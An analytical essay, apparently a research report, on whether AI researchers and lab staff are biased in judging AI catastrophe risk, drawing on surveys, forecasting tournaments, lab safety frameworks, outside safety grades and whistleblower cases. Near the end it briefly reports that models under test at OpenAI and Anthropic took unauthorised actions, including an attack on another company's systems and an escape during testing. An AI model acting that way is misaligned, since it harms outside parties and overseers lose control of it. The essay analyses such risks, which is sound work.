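AI Impacts puts the response rate of the UCL survey at 4%, while the UCL team reports 7.6%, because they count responses differently. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). In the AI Impacts survey, 15% of those invited answered at least one question and 14% reached the last question. AI Impacts faults the UCL team for reporting no effort to reduce or measure bias in who replied. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to take part.

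Grace defends the AI Impacts sample partly by pointing to its low dropout rate. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, and the median answer to the extinction question would still be 5% if everyone who dropped out or skipped it had been among the least worried. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Specialists in AI safety were probably keener to take part, but they made up at most a tenth of respondents, and the median was also 5% among people who had given the subject little thought.

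These arguments are convincing for people who started the survey and then stopped, but less conclusive for the 85% who never answered anything. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. They could then be half of the respondents but only a third of those invited, and the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. A difference that large seems unlikely because the invitation was so vague, but there is little direct evidence either way. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons, and only 12 gave any. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems" and support for slowing AI down.

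The comparison by employer also has a non-response problem. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited, which implies a response rate of about 9%. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Senior staff at the leading labs often belong to both groups, so the survey probably underrepresents them.

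Nonresponse may skew the results for industry and academia differently, which would bias the comparison between them. Worried industry employees might avoid a survey that journalists will quote, which would make the industry median too low. Others may think the subject silly and delete the email, which would make it too high. Nine in ten industry researchers did not respond, so either effect could matter.

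Grace uses the equal medians to argue that recognition of the organisers did not inflate the results. Grace reasons that people in industry were probably more likely to recognise them, yet every group had a median of at least 5%. The same result would occur if industry researchers were less worried than academics but the most concerned among them had replied more often. The argument works only if the two sectors would otherwise have agreed, which is the question here.

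### What an industry average hides

"Industry" in these surveys means any company whose staff publish AI research, including firms that apply AI to medicine, cars or advertising as well as the few labs that train the most powerful models. Suppose that one in ten industry respondents works at a leading lab, and that bias leads each of them to answer 1% instead of 5%. The industry average would fall by only 0.4 percentage points, and the median would probably not move, since most respondents would still answer 5%. The surveys would therefore have found roughly the same results whether or not staff at the leading labs were biased.

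Two sectors can also have the same median even when their answers differ overall. If five industry researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 5% and 10%, and five academics answered 1%, 5%, 5%, 20% and 40%, both groups would have a median of 5%, but their averages would be 4.2% and 14.2%. The real answers varied enough for something similar to happen. Comparing the share of each group that gave 10% or more would be a more sensitive test.

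Differences between the sectors can also cancel out. People in industry might expect faster progress than academics do, because they see unreleased models, but also be more confident that powerful AI will be safe. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance of very powerful AI this century and a 5% chance that it ends in catastrophe, while academics put these figures at 30% and 10%. Both groups would report a total risk of 3%, although people in industry consider the technology half as dangerous. The AI Impacts question about long-run effects partly avoids this problem because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which makes it the better of the two AI Impacts comparisons. The two sectors still gave the same median for an extremely bad outcome.

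Academic AI researchers are not a neutral baseline either, because they depend on the field for their grants and reputations, and some may hope to work for a company later. Equal medians could therefore mean that both groups share the same bias.

### More recent surveys

The comparisons by sector are also getting old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". Opinion may have shifted a good deal since the earlier comparisons. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing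 or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference in results is only weak evidence that opinion has changed. Any change may also have differed between companies and universities.

A panel that answers new questions every month is better suited to tracking such changes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one, LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part in August and September 2025: 57 industry professionals, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. So did 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Analysts could therefore compare people in industry with several groups that have less to gain from AI,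 which the split between industry and academia doesn't allow.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it covered harm caused directly by AI, financial losses from cybercrime, and the chance that a major government restricts the release of a model. Many questions asked respondents for forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress. This would help to separate the two disagreements in the example above, since an industry professional who expects rapid progress but thinks it safe would give a high probability to a scenario of rapid progress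 and a low one to the harm. Some questions also concern events that may happen soon enough and often enough for the forecasts to be scored, and the scores would be better evidence of optimism than any gap between opinions.

For one question about the speed of AI progress, LEAP's organisers asked experts what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario best matched reality. They first reported the answer as the probability of the scenario. After critics objected in the online discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers corrected the report in November 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario for 2030. These answers combine a forecast about AI with a guess about other panellists' opinions. If industry professionals and economists answered differently, they might disagree about AI or only about what the rest of the panel will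 say.

The panel is also small for comparing experts by employer. With 57 industry professionals and 220 other experts, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points in the share of each group who consider some harm likely could be due to chance. Staff of the leading labs can make up only part of the 57, so a bias confined to them would have to be very large to show up in the group's answers.

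## Surveys on researchers' own subfield and own work

Experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ far more by what they study than by who employs them. Specialists in the dangers of AI give higher estimates than outsiders do, which is not what self-serving optimism predicts. The signs of favouritism come instead from how scientists rate their own conduct and discipline.

### Specialists and superforecasters

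The 2022 tournament on existential risk offers the best comparison between specialists and people with no stake in the subject. Clancy (2024) reports in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that participants first made forecasts alone. Specialists and superforecasters then revised their forecasts after talking within their own groups, and again after the organisers merged the groups. Finally, they read the forecasts and arguments of other groups and could change their answers once more. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

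The table gives the median forecasts at the end. "Specialists" here means experts in the subject of the question.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
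| A natural pathogen kills more than 1% | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The table shows how far the specialists and superforecasters disagree about each danger, but not which danger people fear most, because the AI question sets a higher death toll than the other two. For 2100, the AI specialists' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters', compared with 2.6 times for engineered pathogens and 2.2 times for natural ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI.

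The pandemic figures suggest that at least part of the specialists' pessimism has a cause that isn't specific to AI. The gap between specialists and superforecasters also grows with the severity of the outcome. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the yearly risk from advanced biotechnology, and the specialists' figure was 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times for extinction.

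AI specialists gave much higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the superforecasters, who have no stake in the subject. If the specialists were lenient towards their own subject, their probabilities should have been lower. But the suspicion of self-serving optimism concerns people who build AI, and the organisers mostly recruited people who worked on existential risks in universities, research labs and think tanks. The forecasts are also old, since according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

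### Why specialists worry more

If specialists worry more because they know more, four months of argument should have moved the superforecasters towards their view, since both sides had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues found that neither side persuaded the other much. The superforecasters may have been stubborn, or the relevant knowledge may take years to absorb. But the most and least worried participants also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If specialists understood the technology much better, their near-term forecasts should have differed too. Participants disagreed most about the distant future, for which nobody has much evidence.

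The link between knowledge and worry also appears within the AI profession. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, asking how well they knew various concepts. Of the 111 who replied, about 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems would pursue similar sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, so Field concludes that the profession should first teach these basics.

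However, the safety community coined much of this vocabulary, so a test of it partly measures how much time someone has spent in that community. Safety researchers were slightly less familiar than their colleagues with standard machine learning concepts. Each group knew its own literature best, which doesn't show whose risk estimates are better.

Field also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

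| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The third row suggests that part of the disagreement is about capability. People who doubt that current methods can produce AGI have less reason to fear them, even if they consider AGI as dangerous as the safety researchers do. In the fourth row, industry staff were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, which counts against attributing industry's lack of worry to commercial motives. Only about 18 of the respondents worked in industry, though, so small differences between the columns mean little.

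Grace and colleagues divided their much larger sample by how much thought respondents had given to the question. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median 9% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that thinking about the question makes people more worried. More thought presumably improves a forecast, but people who are already concerned also have more reason to think about the subject.

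The difference disappears in the same survey's question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, where both groups gave a median of 5% to extremely bad outcomes. The group that had thought more about the subject gave a higher chance to extremely good outcomes, 15% against 10%. In another of the paper's tables, 71% of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, against 34% of the others. The 71% figure can't be right if the medians are, because a median of 5% means that at least half the group answered 5% or less. The safest conclusion is that people who have thought more about the subject are somewhat more worried on one question and no more worried on another.

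Self-selection is easiest to see among the leaders of the AI safety field. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023. The later date may explain some of the difference between the two groups, but most of it probably reflects who attended the summit. One commenter on the results complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook.

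Specialists may also want their subject to matter, which could explain why pandemic experts show the same pattern as AI experts. This motive would also fit the finding that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI expect more from its best outcomes. But the summit survey gives this explanation little support. Asked where the community should direct more or fewer resources, respondents leaned slightly towards fewer for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Only 15% named technical AI safety research among the fields most in need of significantly more money and people. Someone who inflated the danger to promote the field would be unlikely to answer this way. However, 73% wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, so respondents may have been promoting a newer cause.

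Selection seems the best explanation for safety leaders' very high estimates. For the tournament, it is hard to choose between selection and a habit of overrating the danger one studies, because the table compares specialists only with superforecasters. That comparison doesn't show whether specialists are more pessimistic about their own subject in particular or about everything. Showing that would require comparing, for example, AI specialists' forecasts about pandemics with pandemic specialists' forecasts about AI.

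These surveys compare people who study the dangers of AI with people who mostly don't. None of them asked researchers in different technical branches of AI to rate the danger of one another's work, so a computer vision specialist who plays down the dangers of computer vision would look like any other unworried respondent.

### How scientists rate their own conduct

The best evidence that scientists favour themselves and their own discipline comes from a survey about ethics of researchers in every academic field, reported in *Bounded research ethicality* (Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög, 2024). In 2022 the Swedish statistics agency invited 33,290 researchers and doctoral students at state-funded universities to take part, and 11,050 replied. Respondents first read eight rules of good research practice, such as telling the truth about one's research and being open about methods and commercial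 interests. They then rated how well they followed such rules compared with other researchers in their field, and how well researchers in their field followed them compared with those in other fields.

| Comparison | Better | The same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself against others in one's field | 44% | 55% | less than 1% |
| One's own field against other fields | 29% | 63% | 8% |

Lindkvist and colleagues argue that these beliefs must be inflated, since most members of a group can't be better than its median. But only 44% claimed to be better than their colleagues, and those answers could in principle all be true. If 55% of researchers behaved equally well, 44% behaved better and 1% behaved worse, the median researcher would be one of the 55%. That distribution is very unlikely, though, given how many researchers admit in surveys to questionable practices. Careless researchers may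 also have been less willing to answer a survey about ethics, in which case those who replied really were better than average.

The smaller effect, for whole fields, is harder to explain away. Lindkvist and colleagues divided the sample into 38 subfields, and in every one the average respondent rated their own subfield above the rest of science. They can't all be right, because the worst-behaved subfield must be below the average of the others. The same kind of contradiction would arise if the staff of every AI lab called their own lab the safest. The evidence for individual subfields is weaker, as chance could account for the result in 16 of the 38.

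People who rated themselves highly were only slightly more likely to also favour their field. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.14, so one rating explains about 2% of the variation in the other. If a survey found that AI engineers were modest about their own work, we would therefore learn little about whether they favour their employer.

Researchers' high ratings of their own conduct don't by themselves show that they underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Only one of the eight rules is about avoiding harm to people, animals or the environment, while most of the others deal with honesty, openness and record-keeping. Someone could follow them all and still help to build a dangerous system. The chance of catastrophe also depends on how capable AI becomes and on what other companies and governments do, and a high opinion of one's own ethics needn't affect one's view of either. There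 is also no way to convert the average self-rating, 0.65 points above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, into percentage points of underestimated risk.

The survey is more relevant to the part of the risk that depends on how careful staff are. Staff who estimate the chance of an accident at their lab have to judge whether colleagues run the safety tests properly, report failures and resist pressure to cut corners. If they resemble Swedish scientists, they will judge their colleagues too generously. Lindkvist and colleagues also suggest that researchers who consider themselves more ethical than their peers will pay less attention to guidelines, because the guidelines seem meant for other people. The survey did not test this, but if it is true, researchers' flattering views of themselves could increase the risk itself.

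### Danger in other people's hands

Researchers also tend to worry more about other people's use of AI than about their own. *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 816 research paper authors between November 2023 and April 2024 about using large language models in their work. Under the heading "Not Me, But Them", it describes respondents who trusted themselves with limited, low-risk uses but worried about what colleagues would do. One feared that others would have models write their papers, but reported using them only for editing.

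This observation comes from written comments, and Liao and colleagues did not measure the size of the gap or how many people showed it. The comments might also be accurate. Respondents rated editing as the least risky use, and it was one of the most common, so many of them were using the tools in a safer way than the one they feared. The gap would be a bias only if they overestimated how often their colleagues used the tools in riskier ways. The respondents may also not be typical, because the organisers emailed more than 107,000 authors and fewer than 1% ended up in the analysis.

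In the survey, computer scientists, whose field builds language models, rated using them for editing as more acceptable than social scientists and humanities scholars did, by 0.57 points on a five-point scale. They were also more comfortable telling colleagues and reviewers that they had used the models. But Liao and colleagues report no similar difference between fields in how risky people thought the models were. Familiarity with the technology seems to have changed computer scientists' views of what is normal more than their views of the risks.

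People who used the models more also considered them less risky. Those with a commercial or personal stake may have come to play down the risks of a tool they relied on, or people may have avoided the uses that worried them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

In their written answers to the University College London survey, AI researchers showed a similar tendency to look for problems outside their own work. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of the answers about respondents' greatest worry mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. They describe this as a familiar way of thinking that treats the technology and its creators as neutral and only the uses as a source of problems. They contrast it with "reflexive" worries about the technology itself or the people behind it. They also see some evidence of a moral division of labour, in which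 scientists are responsible for the research and society for what happens next.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. O'Donovan and colleagues' examples of reflexive worries are hype, poor performance, concentration of power, training data, lack of transparency in models and the profit motive. Together these categories account for up to 21% of answers, not far below the share for misuse. The true figure is probably a little lower, because one answer could fall into several categories. Two thirds of respondents also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to pass the blame to users.

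But even a reflexive worry can be about somebody else. Most respondents did not work for companies, so those who wrote that a few corporations control AI or that companies develop it only for profit were criticising the industry, not their own work. Many may also have had companies in mind when they agreed that creators should be responsible. And a respondent who wrote "misuse" may have been right about the biggest danger rather than excusing their own research. To find out whether researchers excuse themselves, a survey would have to ask how much their own research adds to the danger and how much similar research by others adds.

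### Forecasting one's own job

Nobody can check estimates of catastrophe yet, but it will be possible to check some forecasts that AI researchers have made about their own work. Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab chose to. Respondents expected most of the tasks to become feasible within ten years. These six would take longer:

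| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a published machine learning study | 12 | 2035 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a publishable paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |

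Two of the six are parts of the respondents' own job. The survey also asked when whole occupations would become automatable, and respondents' estimate for their own profession changed more than for any other. Among people who gave a date for a 50% chance, the date for "AI researcher" came about 22 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which was possible only because the 2022 date was very distant. The date for surgeons came six years closer, and the date for truck drivers hardly changed.

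Respondents also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. People know the difficult parts of their own job better than those of other jobs, which would make their own seem harder to automate even without vanity. Some respondents may also have reasoned that AI research will be among the last jobs to be automated because, once machines can do it, they will soon learn to do everything else.

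The forecast matters for catastrophe because if AI systems take over AI research, they could speed up their own improvement and leave people less time to make them safe. Researchers who wrongly believe that their jobs won't be automated for decades may therefore underestimate how soon the danger could arrive.

The late dates for the two machine learning tasks don't show that respondents thought their own work uniquely hard to automate. They gave even later dates for mathematics, a field most of them didn't work in, and their date for wiring a house fell between the dates for the two machine learning tasks.

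The forecasts will be hard to score, because a 50% chance by 2042 is compatible with success much sooner or much later. The dates also depend on how the survey asked the question. For high-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% chance 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Because that gap is so large, a late date is weak evidence of what respondents believed about their jobs.

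In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial to compare people's forecasts about their own work with those of outsiders. It gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers forecast beforehand how much time the tools would save them, and estimated the saving again afterwards. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to forecast the saving.

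| Who estimated | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Everyone was too optimistic about the tools, but the programmers who would use them were less so than the outsiders. The programmers' forecasts were closer to the truth, though still wrong about the direction of the effect. An analyst who had only the forecasts and treated the outsiders as the neutral standard would have called the programmers pessimistic about AI. The same mistake could occur in a survey of AI labs that used outsiders' estimates as the standard for judging the staff.

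Experience hardly improved the programmers' estimates. After months of using the tools on their own projects, they still believed that the tools had saved them a fifth of their time. Working closely with a technology evidently doesn't guarantee that people know its effects, at least when nobody shows them the measurements. The trial was about productivity, which people may judge differently from danger, and the programmers used AI tools but didn't build them.

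METR began a larger study in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits finished them 4% faster, but both results were also compatible with no speed-up. METR considered the figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI to help with. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. The original forecast of a 24% time saving was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025, but it may have been about right, or even too low, a year later.

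## What AI companies and their staff say about their own risk

Staff at leading AI companies often say in public that AI could kill everyone, but they rarely say how much of that danger comes from their own employer. Their statements are useful because they come from people the surveys mostly miss, including the leaders of safety teams. But the statements are weaker evidence than survey answers, because the speakers choose when to speak and know their employers are listening.

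### A resignation at Anthropic

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

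Like Amodei's estimate, the 10% refers to AI from any source. Only the remark about the missing plan concerns Anthropic, and it includes no probability. The remark does count against the idea that Hubinger is optimistic about his own work, because his team's job is to find such a plan.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also replied, in a personal capacity. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, this would count against Yampolskiy's argument, which predicts lower estimates from people with more at stake, since senior staff usually hold more shares. But Marks was only giving his impression, and selection could explain the pattern at Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their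 company as the more safety-minded one (Huamani, 2026), so its earliest staff may have joined because they were already worried.

According to CTech, Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers may sound calmer in public than they do in private, which looks like reporting distortion.

Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is unusual because he had worked at both. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood them but were locked in a race. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and that he still held OpenAI equity. He was harsher, then, about the staff of the company in which he still had a financial interest. However, he had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety. He feared competition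 would make it do so later.

### "Better us than them"

Coxon says Anthropic's staff keep building because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Marks likewise said that companies carry on partly out of fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, staff may favour their own lab mainly by overestimating the danger from others.

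Mistral, a French company that lets customers download its models, makes the opposite comparison. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral says it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe, and presents open models as the remedy. Mistral objects to concentrated power, while Anthropic's staff mostly fear losing control of AI. These views can both be true, but each company emphasizes the danger that its own approach seems best suited to prevent.

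Staff who say "better us than them" are making a claim about what would happen if their company left the race, and the claim can be true even if the company is dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12%, and lab A's models account for 4 of those 12 percentage points. Suppose also that if A closed, a less careful rival would hire its researchers and the chance would rise to 13%. A's staff could then truthfully say that A is dangerous and that the world is safer with A in it. An outsider who thinks the chance would fall to 9% without A may agree with the staff about A's models and disagree only about how rivals would respond.

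A round-robin survey should therefore ask how much harm each lab's own models might cause, and ask separately what would happen if that lab left the race. We should be suspicious when staff say that rivals would be worse, because believing this lets them see keeping a well-paid job as a duty. Staff at some labs may still be right, but those at the least careful lab are not, since its rivals are all more careful.

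### Competitors as a yardstick

Several companies have written a comparison with rivals into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to some baseline, such as a world where only competitors' models exist, while absolute risk is the total danger.

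| Company | Provision in the framework, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model |
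| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including downloadable models |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Anthropic argues that the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". It also promises to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and to press the US government to regulate. OpenAI sets stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

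The argument has some force, because refusing to give a terrorist help that a rival's model already provides may protect nobody. But a company that relies on it has to judge a competitor's model, often without knowing about safeguards the competitor keeps confidential. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may wrongly relax its own safeguards if it overestimates the rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards. They suggest that bias could lead companies to overrate their own safety measures and underrate those of others. They did not measure such a bias, but if it exists, these clauses would allow it to weaken safeguards.

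Small marginal risks can also add up to a large total. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and note that a second such model could double the risk. If ten labs each released such a model and the risks were independent, the total risk would be 9.6%, although no lab would have added more than one percentage point.

In other cases, each party's marginal contribution to a harm can be zero. One example is a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Every mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. AI lab staff who think this way could report almost no risk from their employer without being wrong about any fact, so a survey has to specify whether it is asking about absolute or marginal risk.

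Companies could judge one another better if they tested one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, and Williams and colleagues mention the exercise as a possible basis for such judgements. These tests compare how models behave, but they may not reveal all the safeguards behind that behaviour. They also don't measure how likely a company is to cause a catastrophe or what its staff believe. A future exercise could also serve as a small round-robin survey if staff at both companies forecast the results for both sets of models beforehand.

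### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
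|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals matches the reviewers' ranking. But the reviewers still gave it only a D+ for existential safety, meaning its preparation for extreme risks from future systems, and one called its plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The verdict of Hubinger, a senior insider, was not much more favorable. He and the outside reviewers seem to agree on this point, so there is no sign of an own-lab effect here.

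The Future of Life Institute reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI reassure the public in ways that don't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Its reviewers criticized companies for presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. They also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did.

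These grades measure safety practices, mostly as companies disclose them, and nobody can convert a C+ into a probability of catastrophe. Companies earn credit on two of the ten information-sharing indicators by answering the institute's survey and by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The four companies that did not answer the survey came last. They may be careless as well as secretive, or not answering may have lowered their grades.

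Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel that is harsh on every company could still rank them correctly. Mistral's objection that the method penalises open models in particular is more damaging to the ranking.

### Judgements from before the incidents

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unauthorised actions in the outside world, including an attack on another company's systems in July. Such incidents can be used to check earlier judgements of risk. A company that had put the chance of an escape within the year at 1%, for example, would now look overconfident. But AI companies' safety frameworks contained little that could be checked this way. The Future of Life Institute found that their danger thresholds were rarely quantitative. Even a precise threshold only sets when a company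 should act, without estimating how likely that point is to be reached.

The outside reviewers' record is mixed. Using evidence gathered before July, they warned that companies were neglecting the risks of using new models internally, and that OpenAI had completed external testing of a model only after a period of broad internal use. They were right to worry about the time before release, but the July escape happened during a test, and the institute had just named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment.

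Slow disclosure of incidents makes it harder to check for optimism by comparing staff estimates with those of outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece, reports that OpenAI disclosed the July attack only after the victim had announced it, and kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". While incidents stay hidden, staff know of more reasons to worry than outsiders do, so staff could be optimistic even if both groups give the same estimates.

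### The price of speaking

Staff who criticise their employer can lose a lot of money. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to criticise it or lose their vested equity (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements still stopped them from voicing concerns.

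In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which all three deny. According to Koch, one of them claims that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues now have a reason to be wary of outsiders who ask about safety, including survey organisers.

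The law offers limited protection to AI staff who speak about risks. Sayidali and colleagues explain that most American whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worry AI staff are not illegal. An employee who says in a survey that their lab is more dangerous than its rivals is not reporting illegal conduct.

Companies' whistleblowing arrangements have improved somewhat. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published whistleblowing policies, but The Information reports that both also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Before OpenAI updated its policy, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that complaints went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

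Employees can also face milder pressures. Before publishing a post about his upcoming move to Anthropic, Carlsmith showed it to the company's communications staff, though he stressed that the views were his own. Nothing suggests that the staff changed the post, but people who expect their employer to read a draft may soften it themselves.

These pressures probably distort comparisons between labs more than estimates of the total danger. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company but not pessimism about AI, and Hubinger's 10% estimate isn't a criticism of any particular company. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of several leading labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and they could sign it without saying whose lab was worst. Someone who privately thinks their own employer is the most reckless might say in public only that AI is dangerous,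 so public statements could suggest an own-lab effect that does not exist in private.

### Anonymous surveys of staff

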